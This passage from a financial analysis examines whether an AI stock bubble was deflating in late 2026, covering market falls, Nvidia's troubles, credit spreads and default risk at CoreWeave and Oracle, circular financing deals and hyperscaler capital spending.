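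The same study found bubbles in all seven between 2017 and 2021. The Nasdaq lost a third of its value in 2022, which counts as a success for the test, but no recession followed. The later signal has been much less useful to investors so far. Even after falling in autumn 2026, the Nasdaq was about 23 percent higher on 4 December than at the end of January 2025.

### Sornette's log-periodic model

The physicist Didier Sornette tries to predict when a bubble will end. In the model that he developed with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit, traders imitate one another more and more until the market becomes so fragile that a small shock can bring it down. The price p at time t follows:

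ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

The critical time, t_c, is when the bubble is most likely to end. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the price's percentage growth rate keeps rising as t_c approaches. If m is 0.5, the underlying growth rate doubles between sixteen months and four months before t_c.

The cosine term adds swings that come closer together as the critical time approaches, which is why the model is called log-periodic. When ω is about 9, a typical value, each swing is half as long as the last, so prices might peak 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before the critical time. An analyst who saw the first few peaks could work out the critical time from the shrinking gaps between them.

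The equation has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price movements that imitation did not cause. A slightly different starting date can also move the predicted end of a bubble by months. David Brée and Nathan Joseph tested the model on 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven produced fitted numbers within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had given. Brée and Joseph found that the model could have predicted the 2008 crash, but they rejected its explanation of why crashes happen.

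Sornette has also made public forecasts, which are a fairer test of his model than fitting it to past prices. In 2002, he and Wei-Xing Zhou applied a mirror image of the model to the falling American market. They predicted that a recovery would end by early 2003 and that prices would then fall until 2004, but the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003. The model is therefore weak support for any claim about how long an AI decline will last.

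### The October record and the November falls

Some forecasters expected AI shares to fall, but not so soon. On 14 September 2026, the research firm Capital Economics said that AI was in the late stages of a bubble. Its best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027 and that the S&P 500 would fall by at least 20 percent that year, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026).

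On 6 October the S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time, and the Nasdaq Composite also set a record. The rise depended on few companies. Fewer than half of the S&P 500's members were above their average price of the previous 200 days (Randall, 2026, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was still about 5 percent below its August peak (The Straits Times, 2026, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*).

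AI shares then fell and rebounded several times. On 22 October the Nasdaq dropped 2.6 percent and the S&P 500 had its worst day since July (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026). Six days later, gains for Nvidia and Broadcom took the S&P 500 to within 1.2 percent of its record, even though most stocks in the index fell that day (Choe, *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high*, 2026).

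On 2 November the Nasdaq-100 entered its third correction of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). The boom had continued after both of the earlier 10 percent falls.

The worst stretch began on 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next six trading days, its longest losing run since 2020. Inquisitr reported that Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent on 20 November.

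| Close | S&P 500 | Below October record | Nasdaq Composite | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 7,562 | 3% | 25,136 | 52,348 |
| 19 November | 7,176 | 8% | 23,879 | 49,097 |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 12% | 22,618 | 48,147 |
| 27 November | 7,297 | 7% | 24,130 | 50,775 |
| 3 December | 7,406 | 5% | 24,773 | 51,157 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 7% | 24,187 | 50,761 |

Some of these levels are calculated from reported daily and weekly changes, and the record is also an estimate. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) put that day's close 8.2 percent below the record, which implies a record of about 7,817. On that estimate, the drawdown to 20 November was 11.6 percent, and over 70 percent of it came in the final week.

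The S&P 500 then rebounded nearly as abruptly as it had fallen, gaining 5.6 percent in the week to 27 November, its best week since April 2025 (KSL, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008 (The Korea Times, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). By 3 December the S&P 500 had recovered about 55 percent of its loss since the record high, but a 1.5 percent fall the next day cut that to about 43 percent.

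### AI stocks against the rest

If an AI bubble is deflating, AI shares should fall more than other shares, but the evidence for this from the worst week of November looks surprisingly weak. In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq fell 10.0 percent, while the Dow fell 8.0 percent and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, fell 7.5 percent. On 19 November more than 90 percent of the S&P 500's members fell.

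The first part of the rebound was just as broad. Between 20 and 25 November, the Nasdaq rose 4.3 percent, the Dow 4.2 percent and the Russell 2000 4.7 percent, according to figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Investors seem to have sold and then bought back shares of all kinds.

On 4 December, by contrast, more members of the S&P 500 were rising than falling an hour before the close, even though the index was down 1.5 percent. If technology makes up about 35 percent of the index, as it did in late 2025, the sector's 3.8 percent drop accounted for roughly 1.3 percentage points of the index's fall. The other sectors together would have lost about 0.2 percent.

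Over the whole autumn, the Nasdaq lost roughly 6 percent relative to the Dow, far less than the 20 percent that would suggest a deflating bubble. In mid-September the Nasdaq was up 13 percent for the year and the Dow nearly 8 percent. By 4 December the Nasdaq's gain had shrunk to about 4 percent and the Dow's to about 6 percent.

These indexes understate the gap, because the Dow includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, while the Nasdaq includes many companies with little connection to AI. Some individual AI shares have fallen much further. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell on 4 December to its lowest price in more than three years, Xinhua reported. Its shares had lost almost all their gains from the AI boom, while the S&P 500 was only 7 percent below its record.

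### AI profits, interest rates and politics

Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers told MarketWatch on 2 November that people were "questioning some of the assumptions they made about AI". He said investors had assumed for years that all money spent on AI was well spent. But AI shares could also have fallen for reasons that have little to do with whether AI will earn enough.

Higher interest rates could make AI shares fall further than others without any bad news about AI. In September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate for the first time since 2023. Higher rates lower the value of fast-growing companies most, because more of their expected profits lie far in the future. A common formula values a share at D₁/(r − g), where D₁ is next year's dividend, r is the return investors require and g is the dividend's annual growth rate. If r rises from 9 to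 9.5 percent, a company whose dividends grow by 6 percent a year loses 14 percent of its value, while one whose dividends grow by 2 percent loses 7 percent.

Rates do not explain the most recent swings, though. Between 25 November and 3 December, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.85 to 5.08 percent, yet the Nasdaq gained 5 percent. On 4 December the yield fell to 5.02 percent after the weak jobs report, which should have helped AI shares, but they dropped sharply.

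Shares linked to data centres fell sharply on 5 November because investors expected more regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections, according to *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Strict rules could reduce future AI profits, but a fall in share prices for this reason is not evidence that customers have lost interest.

### Nvidia's own troubles

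Nvidia is so large that its problems can move the whole market. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned after the board had opened an investigation involving him, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that finance chief Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Less than two weeks later, by 23 November, Nvidia had reinstated Huang, and the S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025.

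Huang's return may not explain the rebound, since smaller companies gained slightly more than the Nasdaq that week and few of them depend on who runs Nvidia. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management offered another explanation. He thought short-term investors had sold so many technology shares that they would have to buy some back.

The export inquiry is a more serious threat to Nvidia's value. Officials suspect that some of its most advanced chips reached China despite American restrictions. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now*, cites an estimate that demand linked to China may account for as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia permanently lost that much revenue and its profit margin stayed the same, its profits would also fall by 20 percent. That alone could justify a similar fall in its share price, even if demand for AI elsewhere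 were as strong as investors had hoped.

Nvidia's 7.8 percent fall on 4 December had several possible causes. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), senators had questioned Huang the day before, and the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing. That day, investors were also considering a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was behind its revenue target.

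Falls in other companies' shares help separate these causes. AMD lost 8.0 percent and Broadcom 7.8 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). A late filing at Nvidia does not reduce its competitors' sales, although stricter export rules could. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15 percent gain to a 7 percent loss after the report about OpenAI. Tokyo trading ended before the American jobs figures came out, so they cannot explain the reversal. Doubts about AI revenue probably caused much of that day's sell-off.

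Those doubts did not affect every AI company equally. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares briefly reached their highest level since their November debut before slipping to a 1 percent loss. Some investors may have expected OpenAI's customers to move to a rival, which would hurt OpenAI's backers and suppliers without reducing total spending on AI.

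## Bond markets and the financing of AI companies

A company whose shares have fallen can keep building data centres as long as it can borrow. If lenders pull back, it has to cut spending, and its suppliers and builders lose income. Bond prices are therefore a more direct sign of recession risk than share prices. In 2026 the bonds of some AI companies fell to levels that usually indicate financial distress.

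### Why lenders may react before shareholders

A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, and shareholders keep whatever is left over. Lenders therefore share the losses if a company does badly, but not the gains if it does well.

Suppose a neocloud owes $108 million, and investors think its assets are equally likely to end up worth $250 million or $110 million. They then read news suggesting that AI will be either more lucrative than they thought or a flop.

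| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average for lenders | Average for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $250m | $110m | $108m | $72m |
| After the news | $320m | $60m | $84m | $106m |

The debt loses 22 percent of its expected value and the shares gain 47 percent without anyone making a mistake. So when AI bonds fall and AI shares don't, both sets of prices may be correct.

Many investors believe that bond traders are also more alert. Stephanie Link of Hightower Advisors said in MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) that traders in junk bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit ratings, "sniff out problems well in advance of the equity market". The academic evidence is mixed. Viral Acharya and Timothy Johnson found in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives* (2007) that the price of insuring a company's debt moved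 before its share price when bad credit news was coming, especially if the company had many bank lenders. But Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson found in *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* (2015) that share prices usually moved first.

### What a wider spread costs

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a safe government bond. In mid-October CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 15 percent and ten-year government bonds about 5 percent, so its spread was roughly 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points.

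A credit default swap is insurance against default. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. The fee implies a rough probability of default:

P = 1 − e^(−sT/(1 − R))

Here s is the yearly fee as a share of the insured debt, T is the number of years and R is the share of their money that lenders recover after a default. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported a fee of around 1,000 basis points for CoreWeave and a 63 percent chance of default within five years. The formula gives 63 percent if lenders recover half their money, and 57 percent if they recover 40 percent, which is a more common assumption. Both figures probably overstate the default risk investors expect, since the fee includes a reward for bearing that risk.

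A real bond shows how wider spreads affect a data centre. In June 2026 Applied Digital, which builds data centres and leases them out, borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 percent for one that CoreWeave would use. The rate in November 2025 was 10 percent, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). The table assumes that each year's rent, minus running costs, equals 12 percent of the sum borrowed, or $191 million.

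| Interest rate | Where it comes from | Yearly interest | Left over from rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Applied Digital, June 2026 | $111m | $80m |
| 10% | The rate in November 2025 | $159m | $32m |
| 16% | CoreWeave's bonds, mid-October 2026 | $254m | −$64m |

A project that made good money at June's rate would lose money at October's, even with the same tenant paying the same rent.

Companies pay the higher rate only when they borrow new money or replace old debt. CoreWeave still pays 9.75 percent on the $2.75 billion it borrowed in April, although those bonds had fallen to 81 cents on the dollar by 14 October. But many of these companies borrow for fairly short periods, David Royal of the financial company Thrivent told MarketWatch, and "you can't refinance it at 15%".

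CoreWeave constantly needs new money because its spending exceeds its revenue. Analysts expected revenue of nearly $13 billion in 2026, while the company planned $35 billion to $39 billion of capital spending. Even if it spent all of that revenue on chips and buildings, it would need at least $22 billion from other sources. Borrowing that sum at 16 percent instead of 9.75 percent would add about $1.4 billion a year in interest, or about 11 percent of its expected 2026 revenue.

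### From cash to debt

At the start of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres out of profits. In *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected the scale of investment to force companies to rely more on debt. They judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but pointed out that share prices had risen far above the level debt prices implied.

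By July, AI accounted for nearly half of all new American corporate bonds with good credit ratings, according to the economist Torsten Slok (quoted in the blog post *Portents Of Doom*, 2026). Morgan Stanley projected nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment through 2028, about half of which would have to come from outside the companies (cited in Fortune, 2026).

### Hyperscaler spreads in October

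In mid-October Goldman Sachs found that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds were at their widest of the year, while the companies' shares had only begun to fall. According to 许's *高盛抛出“惊悚图表”*, Goldman strategist Louis Miller concluded that either bond investors were too gloomy or the shares had about 15 percent further to fall. The stock market fell sharply in November, which fits the second possibility.

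But the same chart shows that spreads had been almost as wide in July. Anyone who sold the shares then missed a gain of roughly 18 percent by mid-October.

Goldman's broad basket of AI companies had fallen about 25 percent since June relative to the S&P 500 without AI companies. That is much more than the autumn gap between the Nasdaq and the Dow, and it would count as a deflating bubble if it lasted six months.

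### CoreWeave and Oracle

The price of default insurance shows how quickly lenders' confidence in two companies weakened. The last column uses the formula above with a recovery rate of 40 percent.

| Company | Date | Yearly fee, basis points | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | End of June 2026 | 547 | 37% |
| CoreWeave | 12 October | 881 | 52% |
| CoreWeave | 15 October | About 1,000 | 57% |
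| Oracle | November 2025 | Under 60 | Under 5% |
| Oracle | Mid-July 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Oracle | 12 November | About 300 | 22% |
| Oracle | 4 December | 385 | 27% |

CoreWeave's troubles would spread beyond its own bondholders. Goldman counted 20 junk-rated bonds that financed AI data centres, and seven of them were for data centres whose only tenant was CoreWeave. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, all seven bonds would be in trouble at once. The data centres' owners could look for new tenants, but they would be doing so just after the best-known neocloud had failed.

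CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), while Reuters put the figure at around $50 billion in October. New borrowing could explain part of the gap. The company responded to the sell-off by saying its backlog of signed contracts "more than supports" its debts.

Oracle is a safer borrower but has much more debt. In July it had about $117 billion of bonds in the main index of American investment-grade debt, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. That month the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. One more cut would lower S&P's rating to junk. Rules limit how much junk debt many insurers and pension funds can hold, so some would probably have to sell Oracle's bonds.

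Bond investors already treat Oracle much like a junk borrower. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on 4 December, about 3.5 percentage points more than ten-year government bonds. In mid-October, the average junk bond yielded 3.16 points more than government bonds.

*AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) argues that Oracle's credit rating is still six notches too high, because the company has $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and purchase contracts. It also reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico traded at 90 cents on the dollar. Dubitsky has argued since 2025 that Oracle would lose its investment-grade rating, so he is hardly neutral. But his main worry, that about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion backlog depends on OpenAI, which still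 loses money, is easy to check.

### One loop of money, traced

Oracle's contract with OpenAI is an example of a circular deal. OpenAI has promised to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over several years. Oracle borrows to build the data centres and buys Nvidia chips for them. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which helps OpenAI pay Oracle.

Only OpenAI's customers bring in money from outside the loop. When investors learned on 4 December that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20 percent, Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record high.

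The announced value of a circular deal, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, can be much larger than the money that changes hands. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Two months later Nvidia warned in a regulatory filing that the two companies might never sign a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a larger funding round.

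The other arrangement is a kind of guarantee. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This makes lending to CoreWeave safer. But Nvidia would have to pay when demand for computing was weak, which is also when its chip sales would be falling.

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), by two International Monetary Fund economists, gives the best measure of the total. It describes a review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which companies provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If customers failed to deliver 20 percent of that revenue, the shortfall would be $280 billion, spread over many years. That is nearly as large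 as all the equity available to absorb losses before they reach the lenders.

Circular deals can also inflate profits. *Portents Of Doom* quotes an analysis by Baolian Wang, which found that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together recorded $69.2 billion of mostly paper investment gains in the first quarter of 2026. Those gains raised the S&P 500's earnings for the quarter by about 12 percent. If OpenAI or another laboratory later sold shares at a lower price, its investors would have to record losses, which would reduce their profits.

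### Share offerings

Companies like to issue shares when prices are high, so heavy issuance can be a warning. *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler, 2000) found that American shares tended to do poorly after years in which companies raised an unusually large part of their money by selling shares instead of bonds.

A sudden drop in initial public offerings suggests that investors no longer want to buy, and unprofitable companies may then run out of cash. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who keeps the standard count of American offerings, recorded 380 in 2000 and about 80 in 2001.

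There were signs of such reluctance in 2026. OpenAI had planned to list its shares at a value of at least $1 trillion but postponed the sale by July. An analyst quoted in *Portents Of Doom* calculated how much its valuation had grown from each funding round to the next:

| Valuation | Multiple of the previous valuation |
|---|---|
| $157 billion | 1.83 |
| $300 billion | 1.91 |
| $500 billion | 1.67 |
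| $852 billion | 1.70 |
| Planned flotation | 1.23 |

The analyst argues that OpenAI can keep its promises to cloud companies only if each funding round values it more highly than the last. That is too strong, since a company can also raise money at a lower valuation, though its owners must then give up more of the company to pay for the same amount of computing.

Anthropic managed to list its shares in one of the worst weeks of the year for the stock market, selling them at $83 on 19 November 2026. Tangermann reported that they rose above $111, then fell back almost to the offer price within a day. They had recovered by early December. Investors were still willing to finance a fast-growing AI lab, but they had become much less certain about what to pay.

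### Do credit spreads predict recessions?

The most influential evidence comes from Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek's *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations* (2012). They used the prices of thousands of American corporate bonds from 1973 to 2010 to compare each bond with a hypothetical risk-free bond making the same payments. The average gap predicted jobs and output over the following year well.

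They then split the spread into two parts. The first is the compensation that lenders need for a company's own risk of default, estimated from its debts and the behaviour of its shares. The remainder, the excess bond premium, reflects how willing investors are to bear risk in general. The premium accounted for most of the spread's power to predict the economy. A little over a year after the premium rose unexpectedly by about 0.2 percentage points, GDP was about half a percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

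If the average spread rises from 3 to 4 points, the implications for recession risk depend on the cause. If the whole increase reflects heavier borrowing by AI companies, the premium has not changed and the method gives little warning of recession. If companies are as sound as before but lenders have become more fearful, the warning is much stronger, because healthy companies outside AI will also find it harder to borrow.

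Later research mostly supports the finding. Faust and colleagues tested many indicators in *Credit Spreads as Predictors of Real-Time Economic Activity* (2013), using only data available to forecasters at the time. Credit spreads accounted for nearly all of the improvement over a simple forecast. López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek, in *Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle* (2017), found that very cheap credit also tends to precede weak growth by about two years.

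Spreads have also widened without a recession following. In February 2016, for example, the average spread on American junk bonds reached nearly 9 percentage points after a collapse in oil prices hurt energy companies, which had borrowed heavily to drill. That episode resembles the AI case, since most of the trouble was in one indebted industry.

The wider bond market was calm in mid-October 2026, when the average junk spread was only about a third of its 2016 peak. But the spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had risen to 12.67 percentage points from 9.04 in early May. Research by Gilchrist and Zakrajšek suggests that this pattern is a better sign of trouble at risky companies than of an approaching recession. The calm is less reassuring in light of work by López-Salido and colleagues, who found that low spreads have often been followed by much higher ones.

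### How much the largest companies can pay themselves

The bonds of CoreWeave and Oracle are a poor guide to the whole industry. Morgan Stanley's projection implies that companies will still pay for about half of AI infrastructure with their own money, and Azhar sees trouble only if that share falls below 25 percent. In November, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

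In August 2026, the research institute Epoch AI argued from Anthropic's plans that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*). CoreWeave's bonds have since collapsed, but Anthropic's flotation three months after the paper supports the argument.

But the largest companies' strength depends partly on weaker ones. In mid-2026, four big cloud companies had a backlog of about $2.1 trillion in signed contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of it. The two labs made up 49 percent of Microsoft's backlog, 51 percent of Amazon's and 43 percent of Google's. The cloud companies could survive a default by either customer, but they would have far less reason to keep building.

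A financially strong company can protect its lenders by spending less. If Microsoft halved its investment, its bonds would be safer, but its chip suppliers and building contractors would lose billions in sales. Financially strong hyperscalers therefore make a financial crisis less likely, but they don't rule out a recession caused by falling investment.

### Who would bear the losses

When a data centre loses value, its shareholders lose money before its lenders do. If shareholders put $2 billion and lenders put $8 billion into a data centre that later sells for $6 billion, the shareholders lose all their money and the lenders lose a quarter of theirs.

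It is often hard to tell who those owners and lenders are. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture to build a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta rents the buildings, at first for only four years, and has promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves and their value has fallen below a set level. The venture owes the debt, so Meta's own borrowing looks smaller, but Meta keeps some of the risk through its guarantee.

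Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that structures like this increase total borrowing and make risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. Much of the money comes from property companies and from private credit funds, which lend money from insurers, pension funds and other large investors directly to companies. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter regulation, warned in October that financiers were also repackaging data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments. The group compared this to the subprime mortgage boom before 2008, according to Wilkins (2026) in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*.

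The comparison with 2008 is only partly convincing. Many of the losses then fell on banks and funds that had borrowed very short-term, so their lenders could demand repayment within days. Pension funds pay their members over decades and can usually wait, so their losses would make people poorer gradually rather than stop payments across the financial system. The danger is greater if banks have lent heavily to the private credit funds, and nobody outside the industry has a full account of those loans.

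Even holders of ordinary listed bonds complain that they can't see the risks. Oracle's bondholders have sued the company, claiming it hid how much it depended on OpenAI. In early December a judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss the case. The next stage could force Oracle to reveal a figure it has never published, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026).

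## Capital spending on data centres and chips

Tighter credit harms the wider economy mainly when it makes companies build less. When the four largest hyperscalers last reported results, in late October 2026, none had announced a deliberate cut in capital spending. All four spent more in the third quarter than in the second.

### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

| Company | July to September 2026 | Whole of 2026 | 2027 |
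|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9bn | About $220bn | "Significantly" more, no figure |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | About $200bn | About $300bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | About $170bn | No figure |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135bn to $145bn | No figure |

Amazon's figures come from 陆 (2026), *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*; Alphabet's from Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*; Microsoft's from Herrera (2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*; and Meta's from Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Oracle's spending is harder to compare because its financial year ends in May. A projection in Ma (2026), *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, puts the five companies' combined spending at nearly $800 billion for 2026, which leaves roughly $60 billion for Oracle.

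The four companies in the table spent $207 billion in the third quarter. A year earlier, all five together had spent $106 billion, according to *Six reasons to think there's an AI bubble* (Lee and Thompson, 2025).

Spending plans also grew during the year. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. In February it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and in July it raised that to $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The total includes robots and satellites as well as data centres.

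Capital spending now exceeds the cash that most of these companies generate from their operations. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29 percent to $168.3 billion in the year to September, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026). In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its financial year ending in June 2027.

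### The boom as a share of the economy

Company totals are an imprecise measure of the American AI investment boom, because hyperscalers also build abroad and other companies build data centres too. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, instead measures investment within the United States. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year.

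AI investment is already a larger share of GDP than investment in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. In *Financing the AI buildout*, a Brookings paper cited by Furman, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the data-centre boom will also outgrow the railway boom. Azhar put the railway peak at about 4 percent of GDP. If the two measures are comparable, AI investment would have to grow another 60 percent relative to the economy to match that peak.

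AI accounts for only part of that 2.5 percent, since American companies were already buying computers and network equipment before ChatGPT. Furman estimates that spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.3 percent of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend. The gap was on course to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year. A return to trend would therefore remove a little over half of the current total, and foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss because the United States imports most of the equipment.

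Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment has been weak, falling from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22 percent after adjusting for costs, while office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. If data-centre building stopped, contractors would find few other large projects to move to, at least until lower interest rates revived some.

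### Growth can collapse without a cut

Suppose the hyperscalers raise their yearly spending from $400 billion to $800 billion and then to $960 billion.

| Year | Spending | Increase on the year before | Growth in suppliers' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400bn | | |
| 2 | $800bn | $400bn | 100% |
| 3 | $960bn | $160bn | 20% |

If capital spending rises from $400 billion in year 1 to $800 billion in year 2 and $960 billion in year 3, year 3 is a record, but suppliers' sales growth slows from 100% to 20%. Suppliers that had expanded their factories for another $400 billion increase would have capacity for $1,200 billion of orders, and a fifth of it would be idle. They would probably stop building factories. Investment also adds to GDP growth only while it is rising.

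Goldman Sachs forecasts this kind of slowdown, with growth falling from 116 percent in the third quarter of 2026 to about 20 percent by the end of 2027. 许 quotes the bank's strategist Louis Miller as writing that AI capital spending has probably peaked. Miller must have meant that its growth has peaked, since spending still rises in his own figures.

Goldman published that forecast before most of the hyperscalers reported, and Alphabet's results suggest that the peak may come slightly later. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. It spent $27.9 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so its spending growth would rise from 114 percent to at least 126 percent.

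Spending in 2027 and 2028 matters more, and forecasts differ. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted in Gerut's article on Meta, cited total spending of $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. On those figures, growth slows from 96 to 52 percent, but the yearly increase rises slightly, from $386 billion to $410 billion. The projection in Ma is much worse for suppliers. The five hyperscalers would spend $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, so suppliers' sales would grow by about a quarter in 2027 and then stay flat for three years. Chipmakers would be worth far less in that case, even though their customers would be spending more than ever.

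### Which signs appear first

Outsiders learn about a spending cut in stages. The table gives rough dates for when each sign would become visible if a hyperscaler decided in January 2027 to build less.

| Sign | First visible | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spending guidance | Late January or February | Accounting changes and late deliveries also move it |
| Chip orders | Late February, in suppliers' results | Customers may over-order during a shortage, then trim |
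| Cancelled leases | Any time from February, through analysts and brokers | The company may simply prefer another site |
| Construction starts | Spring and summer | Builders finish projects already under way |
| Official investment data | Late July or later | Statisticians revise them, and they include ordinary computers |

Guidance on capital spending is an earlier signal than the spending itself because managers announce plans before carrying them out, but the headline figure can mislead. In July, Microsoft said it would use more operating leases, which accountants treat largely as rent, and fewer finance leases, which count towards its capital spending. This switch lowers the reported figure even if Microsoft uses the same buildings. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) reported that the company expected to spend roughly $175 billion after such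 adjustments.

By October the forecast had fallen to about $170 billion. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said third-quarter spending was lower than expected partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and that demand still exceeded supply. A shortfall in spending can therefore mean that a company can't get enough data centres, rather than that demand is falling.

Cancelled leases have already caused one false alarm. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on several American data centres, and investors took this as a sign of weakening demand. Microsoft was then planning to spend about $80 billion a year, and its plan for 2026 is more than twice that.

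Smaller companies may give an earlier warning than the hyperscalers. Ma suggests that high borrowing costs may force neoclouds to pull back while stronger companies keep building. The hyperscalers next report results in late January and early February. Share prices fell in November, after the October announcements, so investors do not yet know whether the falls changed any company's plans.

### Do shares peak before spending?

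In the two most recent technology busts, share prices fell before capital spending did. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but American business investment kept rising until late that year. The index peaked again in November 2021, while Amazon and Meta kept raising their capital spending in 2022. Both companies spent less in 2023, when share prices were already recovering, so an investor who waited for lower spending would have sold near the bottom.

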